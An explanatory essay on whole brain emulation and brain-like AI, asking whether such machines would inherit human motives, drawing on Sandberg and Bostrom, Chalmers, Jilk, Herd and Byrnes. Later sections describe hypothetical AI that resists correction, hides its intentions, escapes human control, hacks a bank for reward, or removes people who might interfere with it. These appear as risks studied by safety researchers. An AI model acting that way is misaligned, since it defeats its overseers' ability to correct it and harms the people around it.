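# Would emulating the brain give machines human-like minds? The arguments, and what science fiction can and cannot tell us

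## Brain emulation and what "human-like" means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making a computer model of one particular brain. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build software that reproduces its parts and their interactions, and run it on a suitable machine. If the copy were good enough, it would behave essentially as the original brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Science fiction writers took up the idea, often calling it "uploading", well before laboratories could attempt any of it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap that people in the field still use.

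*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists several reasons for attempting emulation, including the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Schons, the survey's project lead, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a similar hope first drew him to the subject, but that he is now less certain of it given the speed of AI development. Whether the hope is justified depends on which human traits an emulation would inherit, and that depends on what its builders copy from the brain.

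### Neurons, connectomes and the three steps

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals add up strongly enough. At junctions called synapses, the spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire, depending on the type of connection. A single neuron often connects to thousands of others. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The later web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives neuron counts of about 300 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, about 140,000 for the fruit fly (with some 50 million synapses), 70 million for the mouse and 86 billion for the human.

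A connectome, the map of a brain's neural connections, leaves out a good deal. It doesn't include the update rules that govern plasticity, the change in synapses with experience. Hormones and other chemicals called neuromodulators also alter how neurons respond to one another, but the electron microscopes used to make most connectomes show little of this chemistry or of the receptors that help set a synapse's strength.

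Emulation therefore takes three steps. Researchers first record activity in a living brain. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but from a few thousand cells at most. Optical methods that make active cells glow can cover about a million neurons in a mouse, though usually too slowly to separate one spike from the next. No one has recorded a whole brain cell by cell in any species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts covered roughly 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*.

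The second step, mapping the structure, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. Software then traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. Complete maps exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

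The next step is to build the model, in which each digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing. The map determines which neurons connect, and the recordings help to set the numbers. To test the model, researchers compare it with recordings they held back, or give it a simulated body and see whether it moves as the animal does. Researchers are limited less by computing power than by a lack of data to set the numbers correctly. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has, yet there is still no great model of the worm. The existing worm and fly models reproduce only particular behaviours.

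### Simulation, emulation and levels of detail

Two systems can do the same thing for different reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside. An emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They take the distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also give it in symbols. Suppose the brain's state $x$ changes according to a rule $f$, and a second rule $g$ turns that state into outward behaviour $O$:

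$$x(t+1)=f(I,x(t)), \qquad O(t)=g(x(t))$$

Here $I$ is the input from the world. The model has its own state $X$, rule of change $F$ and output rule $G$. It simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if it also has $F=f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No model of a brain is likely to reproduce its behaviour exactly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a minute difference at the start grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. By that standard, a good emulation of a woman called Ann would do something that Ann might well have done, even though it couldn't predict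 what she will do next Tuesday. That seems to be enough for questions about character, since character is a matter of tendencies.

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a ladder that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Level 1 represents the brain as high-level information processing, without neurons, and level 2 represents it as a set of connected regions. Level 4 introduces individual spiking neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels and voltages, level 6 the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, and level 7 proteins and gene expression. The levels continue down to quantum interactions at level 11. At more detailed levels, modellers need less theory about what the parts are for, but far more computing power.

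Emulating the brain at any level above the lowest will work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events on the larger scale do not depend on the fine detail of the smaller one. Computers have this property. A program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons are doing, so an engineer can copy the bits and ignore the currents. In a turbulent fluid, however, nobody can predict the large eddies without simulating the small ones. If brains also lacked scale separation, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

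In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. A poll of invited experts is weak evidence, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe it as unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

Sandberg and Bostrom also hypothesize in the roadmap that people could emulate a brain with little understanding of how it works as a whole. This would require a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If that is right, someone could copy a person's bad temper without knowing where in the brain it comes from.

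Calling a model an emulation does not imply that much, however. In the web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues require at minimum that the model include approximately all the neurons, rest on an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a simple point, and run on the timescale of spikes. They do not require plasticity or neuromodulators, although Schons says any viable emulation must include both. So a model could qualify as an emulation under their minimum without learning anything or having any counterpart to hormones.

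### Four things that people confuse

An emulation of a particular person would copy that person's wiring and synapses and, if the theory holds, the memories, skills and habits that depend on them. Science fiction stories about uploading depict this kind of emulation, which is currently hypothetical.

A whole-brain model covers an entire brain but need not copy a particular person's. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, which Schons calls the closest thing so far to a true human brain model. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.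 The model has in common with a human brain the number of neurons and a rough plan of their connections, which is too little to expect it to share that researcher's opinions.

More accurate models may well be generic too. Schons expects the first human emulations to pool data from many people, because no single brain will yield enough, and so to copy what human brains have in common without preserving anyone's personality. The term "digital twin" can obscure this, because it is used for both individual and pooled models. Ruohan Zhang, in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, reserves it for a model of one specific person that keeps receiving new data from that person's living brain. Stanford University uses it for an AI model that its researchers intend to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to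 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026).

Brain-like AI, which some authors call neuromorphic, uses the brain's learning principles without copying any particular brain. What such a system learns depends on its training, and the learning principles alone do not guarantee that it will have hunger, fear or a liking for company.

A language model instead copies the patterns in what people have written, and it may sound more human than any of the others. Schons compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame, without feathers or flapping muscles.

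### Five senses of resembling a human mind

To say that a machine "resembles a human mind" can mean at least five things:

1. It behaves outwardly as a person would.
2. It thinks in the same ways, reaching its answers by similar steps.
3. It has the same motives and temperament.
4. It is the same person as some particular human being.
5. It is conscious, as human beings are.

The roadmap's success criteria are divided slightly differently. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom also list an emulation that could fill a person's social role, one with conscious experience, and one that really continues the original person. They leave these last three criteria largely unexamined because they are poorly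 understood and hard to test, and say it is not obvious whether an emulation that met the earlier criteria would also meet these. Motives fall somewhere within the generic and individual criteria rather than having their own, which makes the list less useful for assessing motives in particular.

An example from Zanichelli and colleagues shows that some of the five claims can be true of a system when others are false. A language model trained on one person's diary can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly, so it does well on outward behaviour within the range of the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model has learned regularities in the text but not the causes that produced them, because a diary contains far too little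 information to determine the state of the writer's brain. It therefore fails to reproduce the author's way of thinking, and because it lacks most of the author's memories, there is little reason to consider it the author. If the diary complains of loneliness every winter, the model will write such complaints too. More pages of good imitation would not show whether anything in the model plays the role that loneliness played in the writer, or whether the model is conscious.

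The mismatch can also run the other way. A successful generic emulation might have thoroughly human motives and be no one in particular.

Motives and temperament matter most to the argument over brain-like machines, because the hope that such a machine would share human values is about what it would want. A disposition is a standing tendency to want, feel or act in a certain way in given circumstances. An innate drive is a motivation built into the brain before learning, such as hunger or the desire for company. Dispositions are hard to check from outside because they cover circumstances that may not have arisen yet. Someone who has only seen a colleague in good times does not know how he behaves when frightened. Similarly, the diary model goes wrong on questions unlike anything in its training.

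Several of these claims rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the view with a deliberately simple account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity presumably plays this role. If a state of an android's circuits played it, the android would be in pain too. The rival identity theory equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state, so it seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our sensations. Behaviourism, an older view, defined mental states by dispositions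 to behave, but it could not easily account for actors, who can learn to produce pain behaviour on cue without feeling pain. Functionalists avoid this problem by defining a mental state by its relations to other inner states as well as to behaviour.

For a functionalist, an emulation that kept all the relevant causal relations would have the original's desires and fears in the full sense, but the diary model would not have them just because it wrote the right sentences. Someone who rejects functionalism can still take emulation seriously. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation could succeed well enough to fill a person's social role without any strong metaphysical assumptions, and that the assumption that different materials can realize the same mental state is needed only for conscious experience. So someone could expect an emulated person to lose his temper just as the original did,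 yet doubt that he felt angry.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether human dispositions would carry over. Copying the neurons, or only the brain's way of learning, might give a machine human drives and temperament. It might also produce a machine that is built like a brain but has quite different drives, or one with no human mind at all.

They also disagree about how far to believe predictions that first appeared in fiction. In a summary of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the team admits that brain emulation "sounds like science fiction" to most people, but replies that rigorous scientists work on it. Schons himself puts the version that fiction favours, the flawless transfer of a whole identity, further up what he calls "the speculation ladder". Sandberg and Bostrom worried in 2008 that a technology existing only in theory invites handwaving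 and untestable claims. To address this, they adopted the writer Nick Szabo's proposal that the designers of such a technology list every assumption not yet tested in a laboratory and propose experiments to test it.

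## The case that a copied brain keeps human dispositions

Since nobody has an emulation to observe, people who expect one to have human motives must argue from what brains are and what copying one would involve. Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's dispositions depend on the causal organisation of the brain: which parts it has, how each part responds to the others, and how those responses change with experience.
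2. An emulation reproduces that organisation finely enough to keep whatever the dispositions depend on.
3. So, in like circumstances, the emulation has like dispositions.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, as Sandberg and Bostrom's notation makes clear, with $f$ and $g$ as the brain's rules of change and output and $F$ and $G$ as the model's. Let $\varphi$ be the relabelling that pairs each brain state with a state of the model. A perfect emulation then satisfies, for every input $I$ and every state $x$,

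$$F(I,\varphi(x))=\varphi(f(I,x)), \qquad G(\varphi(x))=g(x)$$

Suppose the brain and the emulation start in matching states and receive the same input. The first equation implies that their states still match a moment later, and the second implies that they behave alike. The same holds at every later moment and for any input, including inputs nobody thought to test. If a man would panic in a fire, his emulation would panic too, even if neither has ever been in one. A real emulation would satisfy the equations only approximately, so at most we could expect it to be about as likely to panic as he is.

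### Support for the two premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a general reason to accept the first premise. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception.

There is also more specific evidence that changing the workings of a brain can change what its owner pursues, as the premise would suggest. When a hungry animal finds food, a system in its brain releases dopamine, which makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever it did to get the food. Herd, Read and colleagues describe this system and some ways to bypass it in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. Experimenters have electrically stimulated the brain's pleasure centres, in animals from the 1950s and later in people, and euphoric drugs have a similar effect.

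A dualist who thinks a nonphysical mind steers the brain could still reject the premise. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for a version this strong. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

The body complicates the argument a little. Hunger depends on signals from the gut and the blood, so an emulated brain without these signals would not be in circumstances similar to a human brain's. Several critics of Chalmers's paper made related complaints, Francis Heylighen about embodiment and Chris Nunn about culture. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that modellers could also simulate the body and surroundings, or give the system a robot body and intelligent company. This would take more computing power but would not change the argument.

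The second premise is the weaker of the two because it does not distinguish what is possible in principle from what a particular team would build. Chalmers argues that anyone could, in principle, emulate a machine by simulating its physics as closely as necessary, but a team would probably stop at the coarsest level of detail that seemed to work. A model could meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation and still leave out any effect hormones have on a person's temper or attachments, and the second premise would then be false of that model.

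Chalmers's guesses about timing give some idea of how much detail he thinks emulation involves. In the reply he expects modellers to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the brain's global architecture, and a third century for the body and its environment. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". He is a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that emulation might be possible within decades.

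### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers devised his own argument about emulation for a different purpose, namely to show that human-level AI is coming. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
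4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "defeater" to mean something that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

Chalmers considers three objections to the argument. For reasons connected with Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, J. R. Lucas held that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could emulate human thinking. Chalmers believes both objections fail, but he also has a reply that doesn't depend on refuting them. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, yet he allows that these processes are mechanical. If so, engineers could in principle build an artificial system that used them. John Searle and Ned Block raise the third objection, that an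 emulation might lack a mind even if it worked. Chalmers sets this aside for the time being by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour and behavioural dispositions.

That stipulation brings Chalmers's conclusion close to the one about human motives, but his definition of emulation is looser than the one in the equations above. He requires only that internal processes be simulated in enough detail to replicate "approximate patterns" of behaviour. That may be enough for intelligence, but the emulation might pass examinations and hold down a job while being colder or more reckless than the person whose brain was scanned. It would still be AI by Chalmers's definition, though a failure for anyone who wanted a machine with that person's character.

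### Inherited values and specified values

Later in the paper, Chalmers discusses motives as part of values, a term he uses broadly to cover goals, desires and preferences. He distinguishes human-based AI, made by emulating or enhancing human beings, from all other AI. He writes that human-based systems are "likely to have the same basic values as their human sources".

An emulation's less basic values might change with its situation. For example, an emulation with the usual human concern for its own survival might come to care more about emulations than about biological people. The differences would grow if designers ran many copies of one person, or adjusted an emulation's values after setting it up. Chalmers offers almost no separate argument for the claim about basic values. He seems to think it follows from what an emulation is. If so, the claim is only as secure as premise 2.

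With other kinds of AI, developers have to supply the values. If they build a system that follows decision theory, they can choose its values more or less directly by writing its utility function, which scores possible outcomes. If they use learning or artificial evolution, they control only the starting state, the algorithm and the training process. They can reward the actions they like and hope that the right dispositions result. A mistake in the values can look harmless. Chalmers gives the example of a very powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He would not expect humans to survive it in the long run.

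He therefore puts "Human-based AI first (if possible)" at the top of a short list of maxims, followed by human-friendly values for other AI in case that is not possible. He presents this as a matter of human self-interest and leaves open whether creating an objectively better species might be morally preferable.

Chalmers himself describes a limitation of emulation that weakens the maxim. Beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it a more accurate copy of the brain but no more intelligent. To exceed human ability, people would have to run emulations faster, combine them in large groups or modify them. Running them faster or in large groups would put them in circumstances no human has lived in, and modifying them would alter the organisation that was supposed to preserve their values.

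How far an emulation could be altered and still keep its human values may depend on a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values, whereas Kant thought that some values were more rational than others. If Kant was right, a greatly enhanced emulation might reject its human values as irrational, perhaps in favour of better ones. If Hume was right, as Chalmers is inclined to think, greater intelligence would not correct bad values, so it would matter a great deal that the system began with human ones.

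Some people who worry about AI risk have argued for developing emulation first as a safety strategy. Their main argument is that a team designing AI from scratch can make it capable but give it bad motives, and that competition tempts the team to rush the work on motives. They think this is less likely with emulation, because the same brain tissue produces both abilities and motives. On this view, a badly flawed copy of a brain would not think coherently, and a copy that worked at all would have motives close to the original's.

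Proponents also argue that we already know a lot about how humans behave from psychology, law and ordinary experience, while nobody knows as much about how a new AI design would behave. They also expect emulations to improve themselves slowly, because the brain's structure is tangled and no engineer designed it.

The all-or-nothing claim is too strong. *3. Uploading*, an essay in the series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, says that a few percent of people are sociopaths or psychopaths. Many of them reason well. If ordinary variation between brains can remove most of a person's conscience without impairing their intelligence, an error in copying could presumably do the same. Supporters of emulation can reply that the public at least already understands this danger, but that is a smaller advantage than they claimed.

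The strategy also requires emulation to arrive before other kinds of powerful AI. Chalmers thought it unrealistic to deter all other kinds of AI research. Since then, systems trained on text have advanced a great deal, while nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain.

### Social drives in brain-like AI

An argument about copying one person's brain has little bearing on brain-like AI, which copies no particular person. Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) try to extend the case to such AI in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence.) The four also wrote the chapter on goal changes.

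AI safety researchers often warn against anthropomorphic reasoning, or predicting what a machine will do from what a human would do. Jilk and colleagues think the warning is misplaced if the machine's designers have reverse-engineered the essential computations of human thought, because facts about human psychology are then some evidence about the machine.

This does not show that the machine would have human motives, because designers might copy how humans learn without copying what humans want. Jilk and colleagues therefore make a second, bolder claim that drives which promote social interaction may be essential for human-like cognition to develop.

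The proposed mechanism starts with a few hardwired drives, such as curiosity and sociability. These drives are "pre-conceptual", meaning that they operate before the system has any concept of a person, much as a baby feels hunger before it knows what food is. A young system with a social drive would seek out people and attend to them, and so pick up language and ideas that it could hardly have worked out alone.

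A copied brain would also come to value new things as it learned. Herd and colleagues explain that in humans, anything that reliably predicts a reward tends to become rewarding in itself, which is how people come to want money. Similarly, a system that began by liking company might come to like being helpful, because being helpful kept people around. By the time it was highly intelligent, its intelligence and its concern for people would have grown from the same drives.

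If this is right, it is a reason to doubt that the orthogonality thesis applies to brain-like AI. The thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Jilk and colleagues argue that the two would probably be intertwined in a brain-like system.

Herd and colleagues also think that values acquired by association would be sturdier than values written in by hand. In one example they borrow, programmers tell an AI to maximize diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. When the AI learns about quarks, its picture of the world changes, and the old definition may no longer refer to anything clear. In the other, a Christian loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. He may have once helped them to obey God, but he now values helping them for its own sake.

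According to a summary of the 2017 paper posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, another safeguard is that human drives satiate. A person who has eaten enough stops looking for food. A machine whose rewards shrank in the same way would have less reason to pursue any one goal to extremes. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

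Other researchers offer some independent support for the developmental part of the argument. Bolotta and Dumas (2021), in *Social Neuro AI*, argue that human cognition owes much of its power to social and cultural learning. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has shown that infants who understand very little language can already guess what other people are trying to do, and *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) cites his work as evidence that social reasoning comes well before language.

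This makes it plausible that human children need a social drive, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system does. Language models acquired fluent language and much of human culture from text, without the internal drives that animals have. The claim is safer if it covers only systems that learn as children do, from experience with other people. Even then, the drive that learning requires may be fairly limited. To learn from people, a system must pay attention to them and care how they react, but a skilled swindler does both without wishing them well. Herd himself has since written, in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, that he endorses much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions".

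Jilk, in *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, remains more optimistic. He would model all of an AGI on the brain, not just its perception, and raise it "much like a human child, in a caring and supportive environment". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in his book *Superintelligence* that brain-like AI might be the most dangerous kind. Jilk replies that Bostrom was writing when researchers still hoped to prove an AI safe. If no design can be proven safe, our long experience with human minds becomes an advantage, and Jilk calls his approach a "devil you know" strategy.

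He does not promise that its makers would have much control. The AI might absorb human shortcomings along with human culture, and its makers could not know what goals it would have as an adult, just as parents cannot know this about their children. He hopes that one of its lasting goals would be to preserve humanity as the source of its culture, much as many people want to protect animals.

A good upbringing probably wouldn't be enough without the right drives. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, calls it a "perhaps-tempting-but-mistaken" idea that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough to make it safe. One path he considers is to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in the AGI. His objection applies less to the 2017 proposal, which combined upbringing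 with built-in social drives.

More recently, the engineer Ali Minai made a related argument in *Bounded Alignment* (2025). Minai argues that a useful general agent needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to go on learning, and that the same attributes let it deceive and disobey. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible, even in principle. He proposes a lower target, bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. This is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

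Minai would make AGI more like living creatures in its architecture and drives, so that humans and machines could understand one another's motives. He would also teach it values from the beginning, in stages suited to its abilities, much as a child who learns early not to throw tantrums is likely to grow into a more responsible adult. He compares current practice to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, because developers first train a very capable model and then correct its conduct.

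Minai is less confident than Jilk that artificial agents would easily turn out human-like. They would not share human needs, vulnerabilities or expectations of death, and they might be able to copy their own minds. He expects ordinary engineering to produce alien agents, so designers would have to work to make them familiar. He also accepts that the values taught to these agents could fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people.

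### Whether resemblance would make a machine safe

Even if all of this works and an emulation has exactly the motives of the person it copies, those motives may include ambition, spite and, in some people, cruelty. The objection in *3. Uploading* is that uploads would have human desires, but this would not make them safe. Someone like Joseph Stalin can have human desires without caring about other people's desires. Societies have locks and police forces because humans are not reliably aligned with one another.

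Unlike Stalin, an emulation could also run faster than a biological brain, keep backups, copy itself and perhaps improve its own intelligence. A truly aligned agent would have to be less self-interested than even devoted parents are. The essay concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI.

More accurate copying would only preserve the bad motives more faithfully. Proponents mostly answer that the alternatives are worse. Chalmers grants that human-based AI would probably inherit human imperfections, but thinks these are at least ones "that we understand well". *3. Uploading* concedes that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, and are not as badly misaligned as a paperclip maximizer. So the two sides partly disagree about what to compare an emulation with. An emulation of a decent person is much more reassuring when compared with a machine with arbitrary goals than with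 the selfless agent the essay has in mind.

More positively, Herd and colleagues write that most humans are "(arguably) benevolent enough" that with nearly unlimited power they would probably make other people much better off, and would prevent disasters such as nuclear war. They offer no data for this, and it would be hard to get any. The closest thing to a test is the record of autocrats, which *3. Uploading* cites as evidence that very few people can be trusted with such power. That record is also poor evidence, because people who seize power may not be typical of those who might be scanned.

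The same chapter gives a reason to doubt that human motives would stay benevolent in a machine. People's goals drift over a lifetime, and people can corrupt their reward systems with drugs. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that would put its owner into permanent ecstasy, without the usual drawbacks of drugs. Someone who judged the offer by his present goals would refuse it, since he would stop pursuing them, while someone who wanted the most future reward would accept. People seem to reason in both ways.

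A machine that could edit its own reward system would have access to the device. Once it used the device, it would want to keep running undisturbed, and the only certain way to avoid interference is to eliminate the people who might interfere. Designers could try to prevent this by fixing the machine's goals in advance, but they would then face the diamond problem again. Herd and colleagues find that each remedy for one kind of goal change makes another kind worse.

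Some supporters of emulation would instead upload many people, say a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and others, so that the decent majority could restrain any who turned out to be dangerous. Human societies already depend on something like this, but they can do so partly because no single member is vastly more capable than the rest. An emulation that enhanced itself faster than the others might overpower all of them. *3. Uploading* proposes a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. To build that AI, people would first have to solve the alignment problem, which some advocates of uploading had hoped to avoid.

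## The case that a brain-like machine could want very different things

An emulation of a person might be dangerous because people sometimes are. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who doubts that a loving family could make an AGI safe, worries instead that the builders of brain-like AI could copy how a human brain learns and end up with a machine that has no concern for people at all. He makes the case in an online series that he first published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026.

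### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he says that a part learns from scratch if its output is random and useless at first, and becomes helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that starts with random settings learns from scratch in this sense, and so does a blank memory stick, which holds nothing useful until someone saves a file on it.

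Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum all learn from scratch. He defines the cortex and striatum broadly enough to include the hippocampus and the amygdala. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum makes up about 10%. Adding a few smaller areas, Byrnes estimates that over 90% of the brain learns from scratch, and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem.

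The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it works from birth. Evolution has given it reactions that suit the species, such as how to vomit, when to get goosebumps and what to do when food runs short. Some of these reactions don't need the cortex. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another that makes them run away, so they don't have to risk their lives learning to flee by trial and error.

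The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to repeat whatever brings it reward. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that a human cortex learns to do things useful to a human, and a squirrel's learns to do things useful to a squirrel, because they receive different rewards, even if both run roughly similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately simple version, the human brainstem sends a reward for high social status and the squirrel's sends one for burying nuts in the autumn. Similarly, programmers can train the same algorithm to play chess with one reward signal and Go with another.

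On this account, innate drives are the components of the reward signal, and they differ from goals. Nobody is born wanting to get out of debt, and nothing in the brainstem represents debt. That wish develops as a person's drives interact with concepts the cortex has learned.

Byrnes holds that every human motive, including the desire for friendship and the desire for justice, comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his summary of the 2026 changes, gives several reasons. If MuZero, a game-playing AI, always received zero reward, it would make random moves forever and never start pursuing justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Finally, he appeals to Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be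 follows from statements about what is. A cortex without steering could only learn to predict what it will sense next.

The rodent findings are the most direct evidence, although Byrnes is extrapolating when he expects the same of humans. The MuZero example is weaker because it shows only that such a system needs rewards from somewhere. Evolution could still have put some motives in the cortex.

### Three classes of drive

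If Byrnes is right, anyone who builds a brain-like AI has to decide what to reward. Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three classes.

One class contains the drives a machine needs to become intelligent at all. Byrnes's main candidate is curiosity. A system that knows nothing needs a drive to explore, although it might later seek information because doing so had proved useful. Curiosity may not be enough, since a curious system could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore suspects that the system would also need a drive to attend to people, language or technology. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech.

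Another class contains the rest of the human drives, including the social instincts behind love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness, along with hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders.

The last class contains any other drive a designer might invent, such as a drive to increase the balance of a bank account or to design a better solar cell. No animal has ever had such drives. Byrnes would not be surprised if some invented drive turned out to be very good for safety. A drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants would belong to this class, but he says nobody knows how to write one.

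Byrnes puts social instincts among the optional drives mainly because of high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well, and he says they understood language, science and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. If a machine could do everything they could, he says, people would call it AGI without hesitation. Such people can also work out what honour or justice requires, but the answer doesn't move them. He adds that autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM all have general intelligence, though their social instincts differ greatly. SM has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions.

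He concludes that intelligence alone will not supply ethical motives. Suppose someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears and, when you ask why, replies that your ears have no pebbles in them and should. You would not be persuaded, however clever you were, because the reply does not connect with anything you care about. Appeals to fairness would likewise fail to persuade an agent with no drives that could support ethical conduct. It might still act fairly to win allies, but only while it needed them.

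### Why engineers might leave out the social instincts

Byrnes expects researchers to take the shortest route to capable systems, because such systems bring them publications, promotions and grants. That route is to reverse-engineer the Learning Subsystem and add only the drives it needs to work.

Most of the brain's intelligence may come from the learning part. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. The necessary drives may also be fairly easy to build. For a drive to attend to speech, programmers would need little more than software that can distinguish speech from other sounds, which they already have. The circuits behind compassion are much harder to build because nobody knows in detail how they work, and researchers could have an intelligent machine running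 before they find out.

In the meantime they would want the machine to do something useful, and the obvious way is to reward it for the result. Byrnes is sure that almost any machine learning researcher building a money-making AI would write a reward function that referred to the bank balance. He thinks this would work for a while, until the AI became competent enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank's website, and eventually to see that it could make more by escaping human control.

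Developers might notice the bad behaviour and correct it. They already train an agent, watch what it does and, if they don't like it, switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes thinks this is a good method for now. He expects it to fail once an AI plans well enough to treat correction as another obstacle, because it would then have a reason to hide its intentions. Much of the risk depends on whether developers would see clear warnings before that point, and whether they would stop if they did.

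The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in much the same way but thinks the danger is slight. As Byrnes paraphrases him, a cortex without the rest of the brain has no goals and is as harmless as a map on a table. Hawkins attributes greed and the urge for self-preservation to the older parts, which he does not plan to copy. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build only a cortex. A working AGI would also need something to steer it, and its safety would depend on that component, which Hawkins hardly discusses.

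Language models are a partial exception, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks this helps explain why they usually follow instructions sensibly. He doesn't expect that advantage to carry over to a brain-like AI, which would learn mainly from its own rewards.

### Why a loving upbringing would not be enough

Byrnes objects to relying on upbringing because, on this view, experience works on an agent's drives but does not create them. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with plenty of affection and sensible boundaries, and in some cases a person has lost a limb. Byrnes also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a child's response to kind parents is itself a product of evolution, so programmers would have to design the same response into an AI. Without it, an AI built to maximize paperclips would still do so after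 a kind upbringing.

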